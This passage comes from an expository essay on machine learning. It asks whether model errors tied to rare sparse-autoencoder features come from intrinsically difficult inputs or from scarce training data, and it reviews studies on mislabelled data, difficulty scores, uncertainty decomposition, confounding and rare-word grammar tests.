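zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

where zᵢ is the feature's activation and pᵢ is the share of the SAE's training examples on which it fires. For rare features, the logarithm is almost the same as the −ln f in R(x). But R(x) is an average and this is a sum, so an input can also score highly by activating many fairly common features. The MMLU results count active features without sorting them by rarity, so they don't show how much of the increase came from rare ones.

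Typos are also a doubtful example of intrinsic difficulty. At the same typo rate, GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model from OpenAI, lost only 4.8 percentage points, compared with Llama's 15.7, so most of the damaged questions must still have been answerable. The toy model's training stories had practically no typos, so scarce coverage of typos explains its result equally well. Llama's training data must have included many typos in web text, though perhaps few in exam questions.

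Blur and noise in images are better examples because they can permanently destroy information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the activations that ordinary ImageNet photographs produce in image classifiers, then ran artificially corrupted photographs through the same classifiers. In the middle layers of one classifier, the corrupted images clustered by type of corruption, so which features fired depended partly on the corruption and not only on what the picture showed.

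Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe each feature from the 25 training images that activated it most strongly. These descriptions fit the corrupted images worse than the clean ones. For example, a "feathers" feature might fire on a grainy picture of a car. If so, how often feathers appear in the training data would not explain why the network misclassified the car.

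In the classifier's final layer, however, the corrupted images largely overlapped with the clean ones. The network may have removed much of the disturbance by then, so an odd feature in a middle layer might not affect the answer. The researchers tested how well the features can be used to detect unusual images, but did not compare the features of correctly and incorrectly classified images. Their work is evidence that damaged images produce odd activations, but it leaves open whether those activations lead to errors.

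### Features for uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Some features may respond to signs that the model is likely to fail, such as an unfamiliar name. These features could accompany errors on many topics without causing them.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features of this kind by asking Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as unknown if the model got every fact about it wrong, and looked for SAE features that fired on unknown names but not known ones. To exclude features that fire on many kinds of text, they dropped any active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. One of the remaining features fires on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". In a related chat model, they found another feature that fires on passages about undisclosed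 or unknown information. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732.

Even when scarce training data causes an error, the rare feature that accompanies it need not represent what is scarce. A model usually fails to recognise a real song because its training data seldom mentioned it, and the features for unknown names did fire more often on songs released after the models' training data ended. This seems to support the coverage explanation, but the data is short of information about the song, while the feature represents unfamiliarity in general, and large text collections are full of obscure names. Adding more text that activates the feature would therefore achieve little, whereas adding text about the song would help.

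The feature for unknown names may contribute to the failure to recall a fact. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially increased the feature's activation, the parts of the model that look up facts attended less to the name, even when the name was well known.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, offer a better example of features that accompany errors without causing them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 MMLU questions and measured uncertainty by how evenly each model spread its probability over the four answers. They called a feature a pure incorrectness feature if, compared with its activity on confident right answers, it was more active on confident wrong answers but no more active on uncertain right ones. They found 255 of these in Llama.

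The researchers set 137 of the 255 features to zero, one at a time. Accuracy hardly changed for 68% of them, and the average change over all 137 was −0.03%. The average change for 195 features in Gemma was −0.01%. The method could detect larger effects, because zeroing one feature linked only to uncertainty lowered Llama's accuracy by about 10%.

This is the pattern the difficulty explanation predicts, but chance could have produced some of it. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some features will have differed between right and wrong answers by luck, and removing those would change nothing. The pure incorrectness features also predicted errors on new questions barely better than chance. When the researchers split answers into confident and uncertain at the median instead of comparing the extremes,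 only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that classification, and most of the others counted as linked to uncertainty as well.

A few of Llama's errors depended on features linked to both errors and uncertainty. Patel and colleagues selected 55 of these features that could each be removed without lowering accuracy, then removed all 55 together. Llama's accuracy on new questions rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, while removing 55 random features barely changed it. The researchers acknowledge that their features may also represent other things, such as a question's difficulty or subject.

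Uncertainty features may not be rare, which is another problem for this route. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on a GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 features, 307 of which correlated with whether an answer was correct. Those linked to wrong answers included features for hedging and other signs of uncertainty. But only 13 features in the whole SAE fired less than 1% of the time, so at most 13 of the 307 were that rare. Features like these can help predict errors, but they don't explain why errors should come with rare features in particular.

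### Wrong labels

A mislabelled input may have ordinary features. A clear photograph of a coat labelled "shirt" still activates the usual coat features, and only their pairing with that label is rare.

A researcher could check this by recording which labels normally accompany each feature. Suppose a feature fires on 2,000 images in a reference dataset, of which 1,900 are labelled "coat" and 10 "shirt". A second score, the negative natural logarithm of the label's share, is then 0.05 for "coat" and 5.30 for "shirt". If mislabelled images have ordinary values of R(x) but high second scores, their features are normal and only the pairing with the label is odd. To find out which labels are wrong, people would have to relabel the images without knowing the recorded label or the network's answer.

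This check works best for common features. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, define an example as mislabelled if the true probability of its recorded label, given the input, is below a chosen threshold. Where many similar examples nearly all share a label, a different label is probably wrong. Rare features present the same problem as they do for memorisation scores. If a feature fires on only four images, three labelled "coat" and one "shirt", the counts don't show whether the "shirt" label is a mistake or a correct exception. Wrong labels may also be more common on blurred or strange pictures, because annotators find them hard too. In that case wrong labels would accompany rare features after all, because difficult inputs would cause both.

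Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found wrong labels while testing SAE features on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, but it also fired on some sentences labelled "grammatical". Many of these sentences were in fact ungrammatical.

The researchers then had three large language models judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority verdict as the corrected label. By this standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. They also used the corrected labels to rescore three classifiers: the single feature, a classifier using 128 SAE features, and logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) on the model's raw activations. All three were about as accurate as the original labels. On the sentences whose original labels were wrong, the single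 feature did best and logistic regression worst, probably because the two larger classifiers had more adjustable weights to fit the wrong labels they were trained on.

The 25% figure may be too high. When CoLA's makers had native speakers check the labels, the disagreement rate was 13%. People differ over which sentences are acceptable, and three language models could all be stricter than most speakers. Logistic regression also found the mislabelled sentences, so the SAE wasn't essential. Still, the case shows that a feature can reflect the correct answer when the dataset's label is wrong.

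Wrong labels can explain a larger share of a model's errors when the model is more accurate. In one audit, Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, the images used to test classifiers. Wrong labels can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the errors of a network that gets 31% of these images wrong by the recorded labels, but they could explain more than half for a network that gets 10% wrong.

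### Images that all networks get right or wrong

If some inputs are hard in themselves, different networks should fail on the same ones. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, tested this with 13 networks trained on ImageNet, varying their design, starting weights, order of training images and other settings. The networks were right on 69% of the images on average. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If all images had been equally hard and the networks had made their errors independently, those shares would have been less than 1% and practically zero.

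The researchers then compared 11 networks that differed much more from one another. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%, which together make up nearly 60% of the validation set. Wrong labels account for only a small part of the images that every network failed on.

Meding and colleagues showed nine people pairs of images, one that all networks classified correctly and one that none did, and asked which was easier for a network. The participants chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight people then rated 300 images for what might make them hard. The table gives the networks' average accuracy for each rating.

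| Rating | Accuracy of the networks |
|---|---|
| Picture has a clear main category | 64% |
| Picture may have a main category | 44% |
| Picture has no main category | 37% |
| Objects presented normally | 61% |
| Objects presented slightly oddly | 55% |
| Objects presented very oddly | 34% |

A picture with no main category is intrinsically difficult to classify. ImageNet records one label per picture, so if a picture shows a desk, a lamp and a keyboard, a network can name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. Some of ImageNet's classes are also nearly impossible to separate. "Sunglass" was among the ten classes on which the researchers' main network did worst, and ImageNet has another class called "sunglasses". More training pictures would hardly help a network tell the two apart.

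Odd presentation is more ambiguous. A photograph of an animal from behind may show too little to identify it, or it may show enough but from an angle that is rare in the training pictures. The people in the first experiment could have relied on the same oddness when they guessed which images the networks would get wrong. Their 81.4% therefore shows that they could recognise images that networks get wrong, but not whether the errors came from missing information in the image or from a lack of similar training examples.

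To remove differences in the amount of training data, Meding and colleagues generated 100 classes of images made of pure noise, with 20,000 training images in each. The classes differed only in how widely the pixel values spread, with a standard deviation σ of 1 in the first class, 2 in the second and so on. The researchers measured how distinguishable neighbouring classes were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

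KL = ln(σᵢ₊₁ / σᵢ) + σᵢ² / (2σᵢ₊₁²) − ½.

For a single pixel, the divergence falls from 0.32 between the first two classes to 0.0004 between classes 50 and 51. Accuracy was close to 100% for the first 20 classes and then fell as the divergence did. Since all classes had the same number of training images, scarcity cannot explain why some were harder than others. But the researchers did not test whether more images of every class would have reduced the errors. Telling a spread of 99 from one of 100 takes a more precise estimate than telling 1 from 2, so the harder classes may need more examples.

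None of these experiments looked at rare features, so they support only the claim that difficult inputs lead to errors. The evidence that difficult inputs activate rare features comes mainly from the experiments with damaged inputs.

### Shared gaps in the training data

The coverage explanation can also account for the agreement among networks, because networks trained on the same data are affected by the same gaps in it. If ImageNet contained almost no ladles photographed from above, any network trained on it would tend to misclassify them, whatever its design. In the mathematical model of Jiang and colleagues, a feature absent from the training data is unavailable to every network. An image that all networks get wrong could therefore be easy for a network trained on data without those gaps.

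Meding and colleagues partly tested this by training two networks on separate halves of ImageNet. They measured how much the networks' errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical errors. The two networks scored about 0.7, much like networks trained on the same images. This counts against one version of the coverage explanation. If most errors came from kinds of picture that occur only once in the training data, as in Feldman's long-tail argument, the two networks should often have failed on different images, because only one of them would have been trained on the relevant example.

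However, the result provides little evidence about broader gaps. Both halves come from the same collection, so a kind of picture that is rare in one is usually rare in the other. If the whole training set has ten pictures of ladles seen from above, each half has about five.

Networks trained on different collections would provide a better test. The 11 networks included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. But the count allowed one exception, so an image that only CLIP classified correctly still counted as one that all the networks got wrong. It would also help to have people name the objects in these images instead of guessing how networks will do. If people reliably give the recorded answer for a picture that every network gets wrong, the picture contains enough information to classify it, and more or better training examples might correct the error.

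## Whether difficulty can be measured apart from the training data

Researchers can score a picture's difficulty without using a network, for example by asking people to name the object in it. They can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of scarce training data only if the score rises when a picture is blurred or ambiguous but not when the training set contains few pictures like it. If the score also rises with scarcity, comparing inputs with equal scores removes part of the effect of scarcity along with the effect of difficulty.

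### The best possible error

Suppose that, of all the garments that could produce a certain 28 × 28 picture, 60% are shirts, 30% are coats and 10% are pullovers. A predictor that knew these shares would answer "shirt" and be wrong 40% of the time. No predictor that sees only the picture could do better in the long run. In general, the lowest achievable error rate on an input x is

1 − max P(y | x),

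where P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer given x, and the maximum is taken over all possible answers. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. It depends on the input and on the world, but not on any training set, which makes it close to an ideal measure of difficulty.

Researchers can calculate this difficulty only where they know P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A dataset usually contains each photograph once, with one label, and a single label of "shirt" is consistent with a probability of 60% or 100% for that label. Pooling the labels of similar photographs would give an estimate, but it would be least reliable for the rare photographs in dispute, because they have few similar ones.

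The best possible error also doesn't capture all of intrinsic difficulty. A long arithmetic problem has one right answer, so its best possible error is zero, but a real network's error floor on such problems can be well above zero.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Research on uncertainty makes a similar distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the predictor has not learned, often because it had too little data.

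Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, give exact definitions. They start from the fact that many different functions could have produced the same training data. For a model that predicts a number, the expected squared error on an input x is then

σ²(x) + V(x) + (a(x) − m(x))².

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the variance of the noise, averaged over the plausible functions if they disagree about it. The last two terms make up the epistemic part. V(x) is the variance among the plausible functions' values at x, m(x) is the mean of those values, and a(x) is the model's prediction.

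Of the three terms, V(x) corresponds to the coverage explanation, because it is large where the training data leave many possibilities open. The last term can be large even with plentiful data, for example when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Showing that an error is not aleatoric therefore doesn't show that scarce data caused it.

### Human labellers, experts and stronger models

The most direct substitute for the best possible error is disagreement among people. If several people label the same picture, the share who choose each label estimates P(y | x). This takes many labels per picture. If 80% of people would call a picture a shirt and 20% a coat, three labellers will all agree 52% of the time, which makes the picture look unambiguous.

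Disagreement among labellers isn't independent of training data coverage, because people also have more experience with common things. Most labellers have seen thousands of sparrows and few nightjars, and web photographs have a similar imbalance. Labellers may disagree about a sharp picture of a nightjar because they don't know the bird, and their disagreement would then make the picture seem ambiguous when the bird is just rare.

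An ornithologist would recognise the nightjar and could also correct wrong labels, but must look at the same image the network receives. An expert given the full-size photograph will call some pictures easy even though the network's tiny copy has lost the details needed to identify the bird. The choice of pictures also matters, because experts are expensive and a researcher may send them only the network's errors. If the network fails more often on rare inputs, the experts will then examine a larger share of the rare inputs than of the common ones. They will therefore find a higher rate of ambiguous pictures and wrong labels among the rare inputs, even if these flaws are equally common in both groups.

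Using a stronger model to measure difficulty is cheaper. If the model reliably gets a kind of input right, those inputs must contain enough information, because no predictor can beat the best possible error in the long run. This doesn't hold if the model has memorised the test answers. Its failures are much harder to interpret, because a stronger model trained on similar web data may have the same gaps. Images that all networks get wrong present the same problem. Using the stronger model's errors as a difficulty score would then count inputs as difficult because they are scarce on the web.

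### Prediction depth

Between 2021 and 2024, several groups tried instead to derive difficulty scores from the network's behaviour. Their experiments are now dated and mostly used small image classifiers, but they show in detail how scarce training data affects the scores.

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer. At each of a series of layers, they found the 30 training images whose activations were closest to those of the input, and took the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the first layer at which this class matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. If the classes at eight successive layers are dog, cat, dog, dog, cat, cat, cat, cat and the network answers "cat", the prediction depth is five, not two, because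 the class changes back to dog at the third layer.

The researchers trained 250 copies of the same classifier, each on a different random 90% of the training images. Answers with a low prediction depth were more often correct, and the copies agreed on them more often.

Scarcity affects prediction depth directly because the neighbours come from the training set. If a training set contains only ten ostriches, at least 20 of the 30 votes on a new ostrich must come from pictures of something else, so even a clear photograph of an ostrich can get a high prediction depth. The same problem affects one of Baldock and colleagues' checks. Average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, higher for CIFAR-10 and highest for CIFAR-100, which matches most people's idea of how hard these datasets are. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so scarcity may explain part of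 the difference between those two.

Because a single score mixes several kinds of difficulty, Baldock and colleagues measured each image's depth twice, once in networks trained on it and once in networks that were not. The table gives the four extreme combinations of the two depths, with the CIFAR-10 birds they found for each.

| Depth when not trained on | Depth when trained on | Their name for the type | Birds |
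|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare subgroups |

Both depths are high for unclear photographs and for clear photographs from rare subgroups, so the last row covers both explanations. A researcher who used prediction depth to control for difficulty would treat the two kinds of photograph as the same.

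The ostrich row shows that a high depth does not always mean that information is missing from the image. For the 100 most extreme images of this type, the full network was right 25% of the time, but the vote in its fourth layer was right 98% of the time. The way the researchers chose these images partly guarantees the 98% figure, because a low depth in training means that the early layers already pointed to the recorded label. Still, the fourth layer contained the necessary information, and later layers lost it.

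### Learning and forgetting times

Another common measure of difficulty is how long a network takes to learn an example. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, combined it with how quickly the network forgets the example. They split the training data randomly into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly, and then continued training on the second half only. An example's learning time is the pass through the first half after which the network always classifies it correctly. Its second-split forgetting time is the pass through the second half after which the network always misclassifies it.

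A coat labelled "shirt" illustrates why forgetting might help. The network can memorise the wrong label during the first stage, but the second half contains many similar coats with the right label, and training on them soon changes the answer back to "coat". If the example is instead a correctly labelled garment of a very rare kind, the second half contains nothing similar, so the network's answer drifts only slowly. In synthetic data, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and complex ones not at all.

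The method also worked on real images. Maini and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images a random wrong label, and forgetting time identified these with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for learning time. The network's average confidence in the recorded label during the first stage worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

Their experiments on rarity, which are more relevant here, began with photographs in which some viewpoints are much rarer than others, such as buses seen from the front and from behind. A viewpoint's frequency did not correlate strongly with how fast the network learned its images. The researchers suspected that other kinds of difficulty were hiding the effect of rarity, because a rare view can also be simple.

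They therefore built a dataset in which rarity did not depend on what the images showed. CIFAR-100's classes form 20 groups of five, such as a group of trees containing maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Within each group, one class kept all 500 images, and the others were cut to about 250, 125, 62 and 31. The network had to name only the group. In each of 20 runs, they randomly chose which class got which size and which images it kept, so that the naturally hard classes and images were not always the rare ones. Averaged over the runs, learning time correlated strongly with class size.

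The effect of difficulty can thus hide an effect of coverage or be mistaken for one. A weak correlation between rarity and errors in ordinary data is therefore poor evidence against the coverage explanation. The result also shows that learning time is not an independent measure of difficulty, because scarcity alone increased it.

Forgetting time was almost unrelated to class size in the same experiment, but Maini and colleagues found that it mainly detects wrong labels and is hardly affected by an example's complexity. It fails even to detect wrong labels when they are in rare groups. In a synthetic test, the network forgot mislabelled rare examples about as slowly as correctly labelled ones, because the second half contained almost nothing to contradict the wrong labels. The score also exists only for examples that the network trained on, so researchers can't apply it directly to explain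 errors on test inputs.

### A benchmark of difficulty scores

In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) compared 13 scores of this kind, but not prediction depth or second-split forgetting. They took datasets with few known mistakes, altered a known share of the examples in one of eight ways, and checked whether each score singled out the altered ones. The alterations were of three broad types: wrong labels, images from outside the original data, and atypical images. They ran more than 14,000 combinations of score, alteration, dataset, network and random seed.

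The scores did well at finding labels changed at random and images from an unrelated dataset. They did worse when the wrong label was plausible, such as "truck" for a car, and when the image was atypical. Scores based on the network's confidence during training were the best overall. Most scores became much less accurate as the share of altered examples rose.

This benchmark shows how well a score detects a type of difficulty that the researchers added to the data. It doesn't show that a high score identifies the type, and Seedat and colleagues state that the scores cannot be used to determine which type a dataset contains. As with memorisation scores, a high score may indicate a wrong label, which needs correcting, or a valid rare example, which calls for collecting more like it.

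Even the benchmark's atypical images are both rare and missing information. The researchers made them by shifting an image or magnifying it to twice its size. A shifted image is unlike most of the training set, but part of the object also falls outside the frame.

### Splitting a network's uncertainty

The usual way to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of a network and compare their answers. It relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

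H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ).

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' average prediction. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, due to disagreement between the copies, counts as epistemic. The table shows this calculation for two networks choosing between "coat" and "shirt".

| Probabilities of "coat" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
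|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The method relies on copies that have learned enough agreeing that an ambiguous picture is ambiguous, and copies that have learned too little making different guesses. But copies can also agree because they lack the same data. The scam filter described earlier gave a certain kind of scam a probability of 61% after ten updates and 99% after 1,000. Every copy trained this way for ten updates would give the same 61%, so the method would report an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.67 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero. After 1,000 updates on enough distinct examples, the aleatoric figure would fall to 0.06. The message's feature fired only on scams, so the message was never ambiguous, and all of the apparent ambiguity came from too little training.

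If every copy of the model confidently labels a bird against a blue sky as an aeroplane, both estimates will be close to zero, even if the error came from scarce training data.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, tested whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates respond separately to noise. They trained small sets of simple networks on CIFAR-10, swapping the labels of 0% to 50% of the cat and dog training images. As they swapped more labels, the average aleatoric estimate rose and the average epistemic estimate stayed about the same, as they should. But at every noise level, images with higher aleatoric estimates also had higher epistemic ones. The estimates were therefore more useful for detecting a change in the whole dataset than for explaining why a particular image was uncertain. These networks were only about 68% accurate, so stronger ones might behave differently.

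The separation may be worse in networks adapted from a pretrained one, as most current systems are. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, also added label noise and found that it affected the standard epistemic estimate. Their alternative measure reacted less when they trained the whole network from scratch, but both measures got worse when they adapted a pretrained network.

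The two estimates can correlate without being faulty. Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two quantities must correlate. One reason to expect this is that noisy inputs need more training examples than clean ones to be learned equally well. The average of n observations with noise variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, so reaching a variance of 0.04 takes 25 observations when the noise variance is 1 and 100 when it is 4. The same number of examples can therefore be enough for clean inputs and too few for noisy ones.

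### Tests with known answers

To test the estimates, researchers need data with known true values. Wizgall and colleagues made such data from 13 real tables of measurements. They kept the inputs but replaced the recorded outcomes with artificial ones, generated from a known family of functions plus a known amount of noise. They could then calculate how much uncertainty the training data left at each point.

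They also controlled which inputs the training data covered. In half of the tasks, they sorted the inputs by distance from the average input and drew no training examples from the outermost fifth, so about 20% of the test points lay in a region without training data. This did not change the noise at those points, so a good method should raise its epistemic estimate there and keep its aleatoric estimate the same.

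The researchers tested 17 methods on 312 tasks. Across methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty matters most to the coverage explanation, and even the best method's estimates of it were far from exact. The methods ranked much the same whether or not the outer region had training data.

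The true values of aleatoric uncertainty and V(x), the spread among plausible functions, had an average correlation of 0.42. Estimates from a set of several neural networks correlated at 0.36, no more strongly than the true values. Another method's estimates correlated at 1.00, which means that they ranked the inputs identically and could not separate noise from lack of data. A true correlation of 0.42 still leaves many inputs that are noisy but well covered by the training data, or clean but poorly covered, and these can in principle be compared if a method can find them.

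Another test suggests that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty may miss inputs that are rare because they combine ordinary values in an unusual way. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. Most methods detected the red wines easily because their measurements were far from those of the white wines. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The two methods that had done best in the main tests now had AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.55, close to chance, and the highest for any method was only 0.67. The measurements did differ between the two kinds of wine, since a classifier trained to tell them apart reached 0.95.

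All of these tasks involved predicting numbers, so the results may not carry over to classification, where the noise is ambiguity between classes.

### Over-adjustment

Many difficulty scores come from the network whose errors the researcher wants to explain. Scarce training data makes that network less confident, slower to learn an example and later to settle on an answer. A researcher who compares only inputs with equal scores therefore removes part of the effect of scarcity, a problem that statisticians call over-adjustment and that more accurate scores would not solve.

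Confidence is the clearest case of a difficulty measure that depends on the training data. A network is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. If a network is calibrated on rare inputs and on common inputs separately, rare and common inputs with the same confidence have the same error rate. A researcher who compares inputs at equal confidence will then find no effect of rarity, even if rare inputs fail six times as often overall and scarce data is the only reason. Any difference that remains would show that the network is more overconfident on one group than on the other, which is a narrower finding than an effect of scarcity on errors.

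Prediction depth leads to the same mistake in a less obvious way. Suppose a sharp photograph of an ostrich and a blurred photograph of a sparrow both have a depth of 12, the first because the training set has few ostriches and the second because of the blur. They have the same depth, so the researcher treats them as equally difficult. If the network fails equally often on both kinds of photograph, rarity seems to make no difference, although it may be the only reason for the errors on ostriches.

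Scores from outside the network can err in the other direction. Labels from people who know the rare kinds do not depend on the network's training data, but a few labels per input measure ambiguity imprecisely. Inputs with the same score will still differ in difficulty, and if the rare ones tend to be harder, the researcher will attribute too many errors to rarity. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by adding difficulty themselves, for example by blurring randomly chosen rare and common photographs by the same amount. Random selection ensures that the added blur is unrelated to rarity, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity the photographs already had.

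## Whether the correlation survives at equal difficulty

If input difficulty explains the correlation, the model should make errors equally often on equally difficult inputs, whether or not a rare feature fires. If scarce training data explains it, the model should still make more errors on the inputs where the rare feature fires. This comparison is simple when we know which inputs are hard, but it can easily give the wrong answer when we don't.

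### Sorting inputs by difficulty

Suppose a network processes 10,000 test inputs. It fails on 40% of the 1,000 hard ones and on 5% of the 9,000 easy ones. One of its features rarely fires on the training data. In the test set, this feature fires on half of the hard inputs and on 5% of the easy ones, and it has no effect on the network's answers.

The feature is then active on 500 hard inputs and 450 easy ones. The model fails on about 222 of these, or 23.4%, compared with 6.9% of the other 9,050 inputs. The failure rate is more than three times as high when the feature is active, but only because a larger share of those inputs is hard. The model fails on 40% of hard inputs and 5% of easy ones, whether or not the feature is active.

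Suppose the researcher has only an imperfect label for difficulty. It flags 80% of the hard inputs and 5% of the easy ones, and its errors are independent of the feature.

| Inputs compared | Failure rate with the feature | Failure rate without it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.4% | 6.9% | 16.5 |
| Truly hard | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Truly easy | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Flagged as hard | 38.1% | 21.9% | 16.2 |
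| Not flagged | 11.6% | 5.4% | 6.2 |

Among the flagged inputs, the false gap is almost as large as it was before sorting, because the feature carries information about difficulty that the label doesn't capture. Of these inputs, 95% of those with the feature are truly hard, compared with only 48% of those without it, because so many easy inputs lack the feature and some are flagged by mistake. Averaged over all 10,000 inputs, the label removes slightly more than half of the original gap. A much better label that catches 95% of the hard inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the easy ones would still leave a gap of about 2 points.

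### Why more data doesn't help

Epidemiologists call the confounding that remains after adjustment residual confounding. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking*, a review of a field that relies heavily on such adjustments, cites a warning that misclassifying even 10% of cases can prevent adequate control of a confounder. According to the review, researchers seldom consider this problem.

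A larger test set makes the problem worse, because it narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate. In the example, the false gap among flagged inputs is already about six times its standard error, so it would pass any usual significance test. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, used simulations to study this problem in regressions controlling for a badly measured variable. The false positive rate was highest when the sample was large and the measurement moderately reliable, and in some cases it approached 100%.

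*The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports simulations in which a badly measured confounder exaggerated an effect when the confounder and the suspected cause went together and both raised the risk, as in the example. If rare inputs in some dataset tended to be the easy ones, as a rare but simple viewpoint might be, measuring difficulty badly would instead tend to hide a real effect of rarity.

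A gap that remains after sorting by difficulty is therefore weak evidence for the coverage explanation unless it is larger than errors in the difficulty labels would produce. A gap that disappears is also ambiguous if the difficulty score comes from the network itself, because of over-adjustment. Both problems are smaller when researchers directly change rarity or difficulty instead of measuring it in existing data.

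### Frequency bands in legal contracts

Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, shows how little one can conclude without controlling for difficulty. CUAD is a collection of commercial contracts in which experts marked passages belonging to 41 types of clause. Tekin took a public model fine-tuned on CUAD, tested it on 102 contracts, and grouped the clause types by how many training rows contained a marked example. In the table, recall is the share of marked passages that the model found. Precision is the passages it found as a share of those passages plus all the wrong text it returned.

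| Training rows per clause type | Marked passages | Text strings returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 332 | 1,777 | 8,848 | 23.5% | 84.3% |
| 105 to 332 | 667 | 10,995 | 5.3% | 77.8% |
| 104 or fewer | 199 | 10,621 | 1.5% | 77.9% |

Tekin did not interpret the precision column as a strong case for the coverage explanation, although it looks like one, because the amount of training data, the number of marked passages, the meaning of the clauses and the cutoffs for returning an answer all vary together. Tekin also withdrew a causal interpretation of the pattern that had appeared in an earlier draft.

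Most of the fall in precision would have happened even if the model had found every passage. The model searched for each clause type in all 102 contracts, so it had about as many chances to return wrong text for the rare types as for the common ones, but far fewer passages to find. If it had found all 199 passages in the bottom row and returned the same wrong text, precision would have risen only to about 2%. Recall doesn't count wrong text, and it was the same for the middle and bottom rows.

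Scarce examples could also have reduced precision through a badly chosen cutoff, even if the network had learned the clause. Tekin used 62 contracts to set a cutoff for each clause type, aiming to find 90% of the marked passages. For 12 types, no cutoff reached that target, so Tekin's rule was to use the lowest one available, which lets through a lot of wrong text. The types also differ in ways that have nothing to do with frequency. The model had 33% precision on clauses against poaching employees, which appeared in only 10 of the test contracts, but 3% on clauses about services after termination, which appeared in 29.

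### Grammar with common and rare words

A better comparison holds the task fixed and changes only how rare its components are. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) does this for English grammar. It starts from BLiMP, a standard test that gives a language model two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP covers 67 kinds of contrast, such as "this book" against "these book".

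White and Arase rebuilt all 67 contrasts three times, using common, rare and then very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 1,000 sentence pairs per contrast each time. The common words occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, the rare words 250 to 1,600 times, and the very rare words 16 to 160 times. For a few contrasts, they ran out of suitable rare verbs and adjectives and used more common ones. They tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families that had not been trained to follow instructions.

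The average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from sentences with the most common words to those with the rarest, and it fell steadily in every model. In natural logarithms, that makes each word about 13 times less likely. But both sentences in a pair contain mostly the same words, so most of this penalty cancels in the comparison. Average accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.9% with rare ones and 76.0% with very rare ones. Individual models lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points, and larger models did not reliably lose less.

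The average hides large differences between contrasts. White and Arase also asked the models whether each sentence was grammatical and compared the probabilities of "Yes". This table gives the average accuracy of six models on that test, leaving out the smallest Gemma model, whose accuracy was close to chance.

| What the model must judge | Common words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Whether "himself" or "herself" fits the nearest subject | 90.5% | 72.6% |
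| Whether a verb can be made passive | 91.4% | 76.2% |
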